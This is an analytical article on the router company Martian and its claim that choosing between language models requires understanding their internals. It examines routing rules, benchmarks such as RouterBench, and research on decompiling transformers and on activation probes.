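# Martian's "model mapping": the claim that routing between AI models requires understanding their internals

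## 2023: Martian launches a router and calls it applied interpretability

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which fragment should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program can continue the text in a very large collection. A person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about how the model will answer a particular question. Many companies sell access to such models at widely different prices, so anyone who builds a product on them has to choose which one to use.

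A router is software that makes this decision separately for each request. Demand for routers has grown quickly, and Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) ranks them among the hottest areas of business technology. Martian, which Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg founded in San Francisco, entered the field early. Its founders make the unusual claim that a good router must predict how a model will perform before running it, and that this requires understanding the model's internals. If they are right, a company that sells routers has a business reason to fund research that also helps make AI safe.

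### The routing rule

The usual reason to route between models is to save money. The research group LMSYS explains in a post on its own router, *RouteLLM* (2024), that sending every request to the most capable model gives the best answers but is expensive, while smaller models cost less but may give worse answers.

A second reason is that models have different strengths, because their makers train them on different data and tune them for different work. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 small models of similar size on 15 sets of questions and found that no model led on all of them. Intern-S1-mini or Qwen3-8B often led in mathematics, Qwen-Coder or Fin-R1 in programming, and other models in logic.

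Most routers that handle requests one by one apply the same rule, according to Markovic-Voronov, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models*. For each model the router computes

score = predicted quality − λ × cost

and it picks the model with the highest score. The weight λ (lambda) fixes how much quality the customer will give up to save one unit of cost. Take a cheap model that costs 1 unit per request, a strong model that costs 30, and a λ of 0.005:

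| Request | Model | Predicted chance of success | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Cheap | 0.80 | 1 | 0.795 |
| Easy | Strong | 0.90 | 30 | 0.750 |
| Hard | Cheap | 0.30 | 1 | 0.295 |
| Hard | Strong | 0.80 | 30 | 0.650 |

The strong model costs 29 units more, and 29 × 0.005 is 0.145, so it must be at least 14.5 percentage points more likely to succeed to justify the extra cost. Its lead is 10 points on the easy request, so the cheap model is the better choice there. On the hard request its lead is 50 points, so the strong model is the better choice.

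Martian's customers could set this trade-off themselves. *Router Parameters*, a page of the product's documentation, describes a setting called willingness_to_pay, which is the number of dollars that a 10% better answer is worth. A value of ten cents corresponds to a λ of 1 if cost is in dollars. The default is infinity, which makes λ zero, so the router ignores price.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that the rule is optimal for a fixed average budget, given the estimates of quality and cost and a suitable random choice between models whose scores tie. They add that the strategy fails if the quality estimates are inaccurate. For example, if the router wrongly estimates the cheap model's chance of success on the table's hard request at 0.70, that model's score rises to 0.695 and beats the strong model's 0.650. The customer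 then gets an answer from a model that fails seven times out of ten.

### The oracle router

Researchers use an imaginary oracle router as an upper bound on how much perfect prediction could gain. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a router that always sends each request to the model that performs best on it, or to the cheapest of the best models if several tie. Nobody can build one, because it would have to know the results beforehand.

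Martian illustrated the idea on a later version of its home page with five students taking a test. Each answers 20% of the questions correctly, and no two get the same question right, so someone who always knew which student to ask would score 100%.

Martian's example works only if the students' right answers don't overlap and the person asking knows who is good at what, and Martian stated both conditions. If each student instead had an independent one-in-five chance on every question, the best possible score would drop to 67%, the share of questions that at least one student would get right. If all five knew the same fifth of the answers, it would be 20%. Someone who picked a student at random would score about 20% in all of these cases. A router's best possible score therefore depends on how little its models' right answers overlap, and how close it gets depends on how well it predicts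 which model will be right.

Real models overlap a good deal, and routers score well below the ceiling. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores from tests by Li and colleagues: 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for the oracle router. The best router captured about a sixth of the available gain. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a comparison of 21 routing methods, also found routers clustered far below the oracle. It traced this to the difficulty of telling, from a hard request alone, which models will succeed on it. Some of the gap may be impossible for any router to close, since an oracle with hindsight also gets credit for a model's lucky guesses.

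### Prediction from outside and from inside

Everything in the routing rule hangs on the predicted quality, and there are two places to look for it.

Prediction from outside uses only a model's past inputs, outputs and scores. A simple version stores old requests and records which models answered them well. For a new request, the router finds the most similar old ones and favours the model that did best on those. Dekoninck and colleagues note that a small classifier trained on such records can also predict a model's accuracy. Prediction from outside works for any model a customer can send requests to, including those whose makers keep the weights secret.

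Prediction from inside uses a network's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. This approach draws on interpretability, the research into how AI models arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of that research, has the more ambitious aim of identifying the computations a network performs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying those computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

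An engineer could fit a formula that predicts a model's errors from its activations without understanding those activations. Looking inside a model is therefore different from understanding it, but Martian did not distinguish between them in its launch statements.

### The launch in November 2023

Martian first demonstrated its router publicly in March 2023 and came out of stealth on November 15. The Information described it as a five-person startup whose two founders had graduated from the University of Pennsylvania and done AI research there. The company had raised $9 million from NEA, Prosus Ventures, Carya Venture Partners and General Catalyst.

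Prosus published the press release as *Martian Invents Model Router that Beats GPT-4* (2023). GPT-4 was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The announcement's main technical subject was model mapping, which Martian said it had pioneered. The technique takes AI models and "converts them into other forms that are simpler and easier to study". Martian gave the example of converting numbers in matrices into programs that people can read, a goal it pursued further in 2024. It called the router the first tool built with model mapping, and the whole system "the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability".

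*How The Router Works*, in Martian's product documentation, defines mapping slightly more fully, as converting a model into a new format while "preserving the properties we care about". For the router, that property is performance. The mapping lets Martian predict how well a model will do on a request without running the model.

This second definition is much broader than the first. Both a readable program that reproduces a model's computation and a table of the model's average scores by subject would fit it, since each is a simpler form that preserves something about performance. Researchers would count only the program as mechanistic interpretability. The promise not to run the model also rules out reading its activations, which exist only while a model processes an input. A router that strictly keeps the promise has to work from the weights, from a stand-in that takes less compute to run,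 or from past results. Martian did not specify in its launch statements which of these its router used.

Some of Martian's claims to novelty went too far. An early home page called its staff "the only people who can route to the best model" without first running all the others. But Hu and colleagues list several routers from 2023 by other researchers that choose a model before seeing any output. Five of that paper's eight authors, including Upadhyay, worked at Martian. On launch day, the Constellation Research analyst Andy Thurai said in SiliconANGLE's *Martian debuts novel AI model mapping technology* (2023) that many large companies had already built their own models to decide where a request should go. He thought Martian's difficulty would be persuading them to trust its choices over their own research.

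The phrase about mechanistic interpretability is harder to check because it depends on what the router did internally, but the state of the field gives some reason for doubt. More than a year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review Apollo Research compiled from the views of many specialists, said that researchers still had to solve many problems before many of the practical benefits could arrive.

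### The argument in premises

Ginsberg gave the reasoning in the press release: "Routing between models is fundamentally about understanding how they work". He and Upadhyay said more in a 2024 interview with the newsletter Cerebral Valley, where they moved directly from the need to understand models deeply to the need to predict their performance without running them. Written out, the argument goes like this:

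1. Different models succeed on different requests, so a router that chooses well can beat every single model available to it.
2. Running all the models on each request would be slow and expensive, so the router has to predict their performance beforehand.
3. More accurate predictions make for better routing.
4. Accurate prediction requires an understanding of the models' internals.
5. Therefore, better interpretability makes a better router.

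Research on routing supports the first three premises, with a small reservation about premise 2, because some systems, called cascades, run a cheap model first and go on to a stronger one only if the answer looks poor. Premise 4 needs proof, but the founders offered no evidence for it at the launch and treated it as close to obvious.

The claim that routing requires understanding models can seem obvious because "understanding" has a weak sense, knowing how a model behaves, and a strong sense, knowing how it works internally. Ginsberg explained it as knowing what makes models succeed or fail. Someone who has watched a model answer ten thousand questions knows a lot about that without ever having looked at its weights. The press release compares models to employees and remarks that no company would send scientific work to the finance department. But a manager can assign work sensibly using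 job titles and track records, without knowing how employees' brains work.

Martian's own publications are in some tension with the strong sense. Four months after the launch, Hu and colleagues wrote that one advantage of routing is that it treats each language model as an "input-output black box". In *Understanding Intelligence*, its 2026 home page, Martian wrote that theory is what "separates prediction from understanding", and that people built bridges that worked long before Newton. If prediction is possible without understanding, a router may need only prediction.

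The founders would still have a business case under a weaker version of premise 4, in which using models' internals isn't necessary for routing but improves it enough to pay for the research. Showing this would require comparing two routers that are identical except that one also uses information from inside the models. Martian's launch material contains no such comparison. Researchers tested questions of this kind between 2024 and 2026.

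### The performance figures

Martian did publish results for the router as a whole. They date from 2023 and early 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and don't show how a router would perform against the models on sale now.

The main comparison used openai/evals, OpenAI's collection of tests for language models. Ginsberg said at the launch that Martian had outperformed GPT-4 on these tests by routing between several models. Martian's documentation put the average saving at 20%. Its *Benchmarking Router* claimed that Martian beat GPT-4 across hundreds of datasets and invited readers to replicate the results. Plushcap's *Introducing Martian*, an automatic summary of the company's launch post, reports a win on 91.8% of the tasks, but this figure is second-hand and deserves less weight.

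Martian claimed much larger savings elsewhere. It advertised cuts of 20% to 97% in one place on its early home page and up to 98% in another, and wrote "up to 98%+" in a December 2023 post. These figures could all be true of different workloads, but they can't all describe the same set of tests, because the average can't be 20% if the results range from 20% to 97%.

Prices explain a good part of the spread. According to the press release, GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, and 900 times as much as DeciCoder, a specialised model for programming. With a gap of 30 to 1, a customer who moved every request from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 Turbo would save 96.7% with no router at all. Moving about one request in five, picked at random, would save 20%. A saving is therefore impressive only alongside the quality that the customer kept. (Companies quoted by Fortune in August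 2026 put the savings from routing at up to 30% in some cases.)

The founders did give a quality figure for their most striking result, which they described in the Cerebral Valley interview. One customer's system retrieved relevant records from a data warehouse and had a language model use them to answer questions. They said GPT-4 was the most accurate single model, at about 70%, while Martian's router reached 95% at one eightieth of the cost. They did not say how many questions the test included or who graded the answers. A company naturally picks its best case for an interview, and one customer's result cannot show what a typical customer would get.

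Even if these numbers are all correct, they do not show that interpretability produced the router's results, since a router that learned only from past scores could also beat GPT-4 and cut costs. A fair test would compare the router with at least a simple baseline. Hu and colleagues later proposed one, the Zero router, which ignores the request and picks among models at random, in proportions based on their average price and quality. They consider a router significant only if it outperforms this baseline. Martian's launch figures compare its router only with GPT-4.

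Two details from the company suggest that its router relied at least partly on predicting models' behavior without examining their internals. Martian warned customers in its documentation that early tests might disappoint because the router would not yet have adapted to their application, as would be expected of a system that learns from the requests it receives. The founders also told Cerebral Valley that they had seen large gains from routing among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alone. Neither company let outsiders download the weights of the models it was selling, so Martian had only those models' inputs and outputs to work with, unless it studied open models as stand-ins.

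## 2024: readable programs, and a business meant to pay for interpretability

In their 2024 interview with Cerebral Valley, Martian's founders said they wanted to go well beyond routing and eventually "decompile" transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, into transparent code. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into machine instructions that few people can follow, and a decompiler recovers readable code from those instructions.

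To show why this would matter, the founders imagined giving a programmer a sorting algorithm. She knows only its inputs and outputs, what kind of processor it runs on, and that it usually sorts things but sometimes fails. She could rearrange the inputs until the results improved, which the founders likened to prompt engineering, or patch particular outputs, which they likened to fine-tuning. But she could not find the faulty line, test the parts separately or prove that the algorithm sorts every list. The founders thought engineers were in roughly this position with language models. A readable program would let them use debuggers, unit tests and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program has a stated property).

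The analogy makes the plan look a little more feasible than it is, because sorting has a short, exact specification, which is to return the same items in order. Nobody can write such a specification for giving good legal advice. Even if a language model were perfectly decompiled, engineers could check it only for properties they know how to state.

In early 2024, decompiling was still a research goal. The founders said a new colleague, who had left his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania to join them, was working on ways to extract features and algorithms from transformers. They expected the results to improve routing first and make full decompiling possible later. Martian also advertised for a research scientist who could "develop and scale up" model mapping methods.

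### Translation as a functor

Martian gave the idea a mathematical form on its blog. According to Plushcap's *Model Mapping*, an automatic summary of the post, the company proposed to turn networks into verifiable programs with the help of category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect and combine. The standard definition of a category, which *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (2024) sets out for machine learning, has these ingredients:

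- Objects. For a network, these can be the sets of values that may appear between one layer and the next.
- Arrows from one object to another. For a network, these are the layers, each of which turns one set of values into another.
- Composition. If arrow f leads from X to Y and arrow g from Y to Z, there is an arrow g∘f ("g after f") from X to Z.

Every object also has an identity arrow, which changes nothing, and the grouping of a chain of arrows makes no difference to the result.

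A functor F translates one category into another. It sends each object to an object and each arrow to an arrow, preserves identities, and obeys the rule that *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) calls compositionality:

F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f)

In other words, translating the whole gives the same result as translating the parts and joining them. If a decompiler's translations obey this rule, engineers can translate a large network layer by layer and rely on the assembled program.

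A very small network can serve as an example. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Let step(z) be 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. The network has two steps:

f: h₁ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and h₂ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

g: y = step(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5)

The value h₁ is 1 when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is 1 when both are. If F turns 1 into true and 0 into false, each step becomes one line of a program:

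F(f): p, q = (a or b), (a and b)

F(g): r = p and not q

Someone could also translate the whole network at once, by writing down its output in all four cases and noticing that "a differs from b" describes them. The two translations agree:

| Inputs | h₁, h₂ | Network's output | Two-line program | "a differs from b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | false | false |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | true | true |
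| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | true | true |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | false | false |

They behave the same way, but they are different programs, and only the two-line version follows the network's own steps. The equation therefore holds only if programs that behave alike count as the same arrow. But then it cannot distinguish a program that works the way the network does from one that merely gives the same answers, and mechanistic interpretability is about that difference.

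The rule also does not determine which properties the translation must keep. A functor that sends every object to a single object and every layer to the instruction "do nothing" obeys the equation but destroys all the information. On a later home page, Martian said its simplified representations should maintain performance, accuracy and ethical behaviour. Engineers can measure the first two on a given test, but they have no agreed measure of the third.

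The equation also does not provide a way to find the translation. Four cases are enough for the toy network, but a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰.

Errors are another difficulty, because real networks compute with continuous numbers that a short program will usually only approximate. Suppose the translation of f is off by at most ε₁, the translation of g by at most ε₂, and g can magnify a difference in its input by a factor of up to L. The combined program is then off by at most Lε₁ + ε₂. Over ten layers with the same error ε and an L of 2, the bound grows to 1,023ε, so an error of 0.1% at each layer could add up to more than 100%. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) deliberately requires a related condition to hold only approximately when comparing brains with neural networks. A decompiler meant to support formal verification would need a proven limit on the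 error.

### Sparse autoencoders as an example

According to Plushcap's *Scaling AI Interpretability*, another automatic summary, a Martian post presented sparse autoencoders, an existing technique, as a case of model mapping.

These address the problem that a single neuron in a language model rarely stands for a single concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons, in which the first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Pairs of 512 neurons could represent 130,816 concepts, far too many for a person to sort by hand.

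A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the original activations from the few that remain. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. In the best case, each feature stands for something a person can name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to extract interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic first put this work online in 2024.

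Martian chose this example because inspecting models by hand becomes hopeless as they grow, while a sparse autoencoder separates the features automatically and moves the model's representations into a more readable space. That fits the company's broad definition of model mapping, but a sparse autoencoder is incomplete as a functor. It translates the values at one point in the network (an object) but not the layer that acts on them next (an arrow), and accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the next layer will treat the copy like the original. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a post on an individual researcher's blog, reports this failure in a common setup where the number of active features is fixed. In larger models, the usual reconstruction score looked better, but the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well.

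A sparse autoencoder needs a model's activations, so Martian could not have trained one on a closed model such as GPT-4. Readable features also do not always make the best predictors, which matters for a router. In a February 2026 interview, Latent Space and the interpretability company Goodfire discussed why these features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent or personal data.

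### How far decompiling has come

Martian does not appear to have published a program extracted from a language model. The two posts that explain the idea are only 952 and 2,088 words long. According to Plushcap's *AI Safety Grant Update*, a team that Martian funded developed a way to transfer safety behaviours from one language model to another. This method could be useful to a company that works with many models, but it does not turn any of them into code.

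Academic researchers have come closer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. The transformers had been trained on formal tasks such as copying a sequence or matching brackets. The researchers also proved that a transformer built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can be translated exactly from its weights if one rescaling operation in it is linear.

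The program's length is a problem because each route by which information can travel through the network becomes a separate variable. If every layer has twelve attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words to draw on, two starting variables become 27 after the first layer and 352 after the second. The same construction would produce about 49 trillion variables over the twelve layers of the smallest GPT-2.

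Huang and colleagues therefore remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output and replace others with simple standard operations. They accept the simplified program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the model's prediction at every position that counts. The method often produced short, readable programs for models that could handle inputs longer than those in training, but it did not work on models that failed on longer inputs.

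In this work, the researchers answered, for small models, the questions that the functor equation leaves open. They chose a property to preserve and found a way to search for the program. They measured the error on examples but did not prove a limit on it for all inputs. Their result also suggests that, in decompiling, translating a model exactly is easier than making the translation short enough to read.

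In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas worked with larger models but translated less of each. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of what an attention head attends to in sample texts and asked it for a Python program that predicts this from the text alone. They did this for every head in four models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, for about $150 in total. The best programs overlapped with the real attention patterns by 69% on average in GPT-2 and 79% in the largest model.

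When the researchers replaced a quarter of the attention heads with programs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16%. This was a meaningful test because the programs had to do the heads' work inside the running model. But the programs only selected which parts of the text to draw on, and the original network still processed the information from those parts. In one model, TinyLlama, switching the same heads off did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so the heads that are easiest to translate into programs may be the ones that matter least.

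OpenAI researchers have tried making networks easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained models in which most weights are zero. The circuits for simple tasks, meaning the parts of the network that suffice to perform them, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. They also trained "bridges" that convert activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that a computation can switch models partway through and still work well. The bridges resemble Martian's functor because translating before or after a layer should give the same result. *Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts working Python from a transformer designed for the purpose. But companies sell ordinary, dense models, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that explanations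 of single weights, often possible in sparse models, mostly fail in dense ones.

The strongest language models can now do the reverse and compile programs into weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra wrote out a network that plays the arcade game Breakout and has only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Researchers can test a decompiler on such networks because they already know which program it should recover.

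This work supports the founders' belief that networks can contain readable algorithms, but it has not yet turned a whole commercial language model into a readable program.

### The incentive argument

The founders also had an argument about who would pay for such research. They told Cerebral Valley that a problem is worth working on if people want it solved and nobody else would solve it well. A hot-dog stand fails this test because, although hunger is an important problem, someone else will sell hot dogs. They thought interpretability passed. Companies, they argued, spend most of their research money on improving their main product. The largest AI companies sell capable models, so they spend it on computing power and data, while a router company would pay to understand models because its product is the choice between them.

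Events at OpenAI soon made the first half of this argument look stronger. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team for controlling AI much smarter than people, left in 2024. Fortune (2025) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of highly capable AI remained. Martian responded to the departures with a post that presented its own business as a better model, according to Plushcap's *AI Safety vs Capitalism*.

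The second half depends on the disputed premise from the launch, that knowing a model's internals makes for better routing. Even if the premise is true, it isn't enough, because a company has reason to fund only whatever improves its product most for the money. If a million dollars of interpretability research would make a router one percentage point more accurate, but spending the same sum on grading past answers would add three points, the company should spend the money on grading.

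Profit can also conflict with safety. Martian could keep its discoveries secret so that rival routing companies can't use them for free, but then the companies that build the models couldn't use them to make the models safer.

### Who else studies models' internals

The founders said, "Without Martian, nobody else is going to do this", which, taken literally, was wrong even then. Astral Codex Ten dates the first big breakthrough by Anthropic's interpretability researchers to 2023, and Templeton and colleagues' study has 26 authors. At Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda's team built Gemma Scope, a tool for looking inside models (Cerrato and Halamka, 2025). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was written by specialists from both companies, universities and non-profits.

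Other groups are also working toward the kind of guarantees the founders hope for. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross discusses his work on using interpretability to prove how well a model performs. ARC, a non-profit, hopes to use structure found during training to estimate a model's chance of catastrophic failure without waiting for the failure to appear in tests.

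Investors have also backed interpretability as a business in its own right. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) put Goodfire's value at $1.25 billion. Goodfire names the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, among its partners.

This evidence does not contradict the founders' narrower claim that most of the billions the big AI companies raise goes into training new models. Interpretability may well get less money than it deserves. But a company can have a reason to study models' internals without selling a router.

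### The routing market in 2026

If the incentive were strong, other router companies should feel it too, and by 2026 there were many. Mills (2026) reported in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. OpenRouter had 8 million users and offered 400 models. Meta was reportedly building a competitor called Switchboard.

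Mills attributes the boom to worries about cost and to companies' wish to keep their data away from the big AI developers. Router companies also advertise how easy it is to start. TrustedRouter, one of the newer ones, offers end-to-end encryption. Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026) describes it as matching each query to a suitable model at the most efficient price. Capelouto's *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (2026) places it in a "growing crop" of companies that promise lower costs and less dependence on any one developer. These accounts of the competition do not mention interpretability. Some router companies may research it quietly, but customers and investors are rewarding routing without it.

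Martian's own sales pitch was similar. When the consulting firm Accenture invested in the company in September 2024, it described a router that finds the model with "the best result at the lowest cost".

Martian has a reasonable reply, part of which appears on its 2026 home page. Martian argues there that interpretability will need enormous computing resources, which it plans to pay for with products whose sales grow with the use of language models. On this view, as long as the router makes money, not every discovery about models' internals has to improve it. But any profitable product could pay for research this way. The research would then depend on the founders' commitment rather than on market pressure, and new owners might not share that commitment.

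A better reply is that the market is young. As model prices fall, routers sold mainly on savings will have less to offer and may need to compete on how well they choose models. Router companies also have more access to model internals than Martian had in 2023. Mills reports that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open, so a router company could examine their weights and activations.

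The Japanese company Rakuten already uses interpretability to detect personal information in requests and keep it from reaching outside model providers, Latent Space reports. This is a commercial use of interpretability that affects where data goes, but it does not predict which model will answer a request best. Martian would need to show that customers will also pay for interpretability because it helps them choose a better model.

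## 2024 to 2026: does predicting a model require looking inside it?

In March 2024, Martian helped publish some of the first useful evidence on whether predicting a model accurately requires understanding its internals, as the company claims.

### RouterBench

For RouterBench, Hu and colleagues recorded how 11 language models did on 64 tasks from eight public datasets, a total of 405,467 outcomes. Each record holds the model's answer, a quality score and the cost, so anyone can test a router without paying to run the models again. The datasets cover mathematics, programming, conversation, common sense and general knowledge. According to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), 57 of the 64 tasks come from MMLU, a single collection of exam questions, so the tasks are less varied than their number suggests.

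The researchers built two kinds of predictive router. One averaged each model's scores on similar past requests, and the other was a small neural network. Both received only an embedding of the request, a list of numbers that a separate text model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Neither used the weights or activations of the 11 models, five of which were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

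Both routers matched the best single model at a similar or lower cost, but neither clearly beat the Zero router, the baseline that ignores the request. They beat it on two datasets, roughly matched it on two and did worse on two. The oracle router did far better than everything else. On MMLU, the best single model, GPT-4, scored 82.8%, while the oracle scored 95.7% at about a fourteenth of the cost.

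The routers did better on 800 questions from users of a search company that was one of Martian's clients. There they clearly beat the Zero router, and Hu and colleagues found that they could detect words such as "2024" in a question and send it to a model with web access. This test was the closest to Martian's actual business, and learning that a model can search the web doesn't require studying its weights.

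### Nearest-neighbour routing

The router that averages past scores uses a method called k-nearest neighbours, or kNN:

1. Compute the embedding of the new request.
2. Compare it with the embeddings of stored requests and find the k most similar ones.
3. Average each model's scores on those k requests. If k is 5, and a cheap model got two of them right while a strong model got four right, their predicted chances of success are 0.4 and 0.8.
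4. Use these averages as the predicted quality in the routing rule.

*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared kNN with more elaborate routers. kNN with 100 neighbours scored 52.7 and a simple linear formula scored 53.1, while random choice averaged 40.4 and the oracle router 64.9. Routers built on graph networks or attention scored between 47.3 and 51.8 with the same number of neighbours, and took at least 13 times as long to choose.

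Li explains kNN's success by a property called locality, which means that any given model performs about equally well on requests that are close together. Formally, if two requests lie within a distance δ of each other, the model's performance on them differs by at most ε(δ), which shrinks to zero as δ does. On two RouterBench datasets, Li found that the models' rankings agreed less on requests that were further apart (the correlations between distance and agreement were −0.82 and −0.88).

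Li also proved that the number of stored requests kNN needs grows in proportion to 1/δᵈ, where d is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings really vary. Halving δ therefore multiplies the data required by 2ᵈ. Li estimated d at roughly 2 to 28 for RouterBench, so the factor ranges from 4 to about 268 million. Learning which models suit which broad kinds of request may take little data, but finer distinctions could take more than anyone will collect.

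Larger experiments are consistent with this. In *The Routing Plateau*, kNN came first or second on all five benchmarks, yet the best routers remained 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. The researchers then increased the training data from 23,000 requests to 302,000, switched to a larger text encoder and tuned it for routing. Accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average and was still 13 points short of the oracle. Luck explains little of the gap, because about 93% of it remained when they sampled ten answers from each model and used the majority result.

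The routers had mostly learned which models are strong overall. They kept choosing those models even on requests that few models could answer, and these requests accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. LLMRouterBench also found that most routers performed alike and that some widely used commercial routers did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

A company can build a competitive router without any knowledge of models' internals. But routers that see only the text of a request seem to have stalled, so the weaker version of Martian's premise, that looking inside models helps, could still be true. *The Routing Plateau* proposes a different remedy, which is to let a model start its answer and route the request based on what it writes. That would require running models, which Martian promised to avoid.

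### Three meanings of "without running the model"

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole request, a stage called prefill, which produces activations for every fragment of the text. Then it writes its answer one fragment at a time. "Without running the model" can therefore mean three different things:

| Meaning | What the router can use | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
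| The model does no computation at all | The model's past scores or its weights | Graded answers, or access to the weights |
| The model reads the request but writes nothing | The model's own activations | Access to its weights, and a reading of the request by every candidate |
| A stand-in, usually smaller, reads the request | The stand-in's activations and the candidates' past scores | Access to the stand-in's weights |

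Reading a request without answering it takes some computation, but less than generating a long answer. *IntroLM* (2026) wastes even less. A small model reads the request and estimates whether it can handle it. If the estimate is high enough, the same model writes the answer, reusing the work it has already done. Otherwise the router sends the request to a larger model.

### Probes on a model's own activations

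Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested how well activations predict success after a model has read a question and before it answers. They gave trivia questions to six open models, recorded the activations at the end of each question and graded the answers. They then trained one of the simplest possible linear probes. Let μ₁ be the average activations for questions the model got right, μ₀ the average for those it got wrong, and m the midpoint between them. A new question with activations h gets the score

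score = (h − m) · w / |w|, where w = μ₁ − μ₀

Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which is positive, so it lies on the side of the right answers. The second activation makes no difference because its average was the same in both groups.

The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also trained classifiers on embeddings of the questions, without using the model's internals. These classifiers were slightly better than the probes on new trivia questions. On subjects absent from both methods' training data, the probes beat the best alternative by 0.05 to 0.18 for locating cities, 0.10 to 0.22 for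 birth years and 0.04 to 0.15 for Olympic medals. Every method failed on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, where the probes did little better than chance.

Probes can work in mathematics if researchers train them on it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for a small mathematical model, against 0.64 for a classifier based on word counts in the question, which is a weaker baseline than the embeddings that good routers use. On the MATH benchmark, their probe-based router matched the 92% accuracy of the best option, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning effort, at about 70% lower cost.

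The probes got worse as models reasoned for longer. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC to 0.76, but the same change worsened predictions of how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts. This is a problem for routers because the most capable models now reason at length before they answer.

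Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested probes on competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes predicted these human ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. The activations after reading a problem thus contain a good deal of information about the problem itself, but less about whether the model will solve it.

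### Predicting one model from another's activations

If much of the useful information concerns the request, another model's activations might serve just as well. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, tested this at the chip company NVIDIA. In their system, open models read the request, and a small network turns their activations into a predicted chance of success for every candidate, including closed ones. They compared it with a wide range of routers that see only the text. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the best single model, in percentage points:

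| Candidates | Router using activations | Best text-based router | kNN | Oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | +10.9 | +8.3 | +5.8 | +23.9 |
| 20 small models | +4.2 | +2.8 | +2.5 | +20.8 |
| 9 models of mixed size | +1.2 | +1.1 | −1.9 | +7.2 |

This is the best evidence that activations improve routing. The advantage is clear among the large models but almost disappears in the mixed group, which included the newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine models answered more than half of those questions correctly, so there was less for any router to gain.

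The stand-in model's size may explain part of the advantage. The best stand-in, Qwen3.5-122B, has 122 billion parameters, and simple probes on its activations averaged an AUROC of 0.850 for the large models. Probes on the much smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.798, about the same as the best text-based router's 0.804. A fairer test would give the text-based routers an embedding from an equally large model.

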